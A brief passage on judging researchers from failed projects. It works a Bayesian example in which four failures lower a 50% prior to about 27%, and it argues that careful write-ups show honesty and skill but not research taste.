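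Even perfect documentation of failed projects can't show that the ideas were worth trying. If good researchers succeed 30% of the time and weak ones 10%, as in the grant renewal example, four failures in a row should lower an evaluator's estimate of the probability that someone is good from 50% to 27%. Careful write-ups of all four would show that the person is honest and runs experiments well. To judge their research taste, the evaluator would still need to ask why each idea had seemed promising and whether other specialists had thought so at the time.
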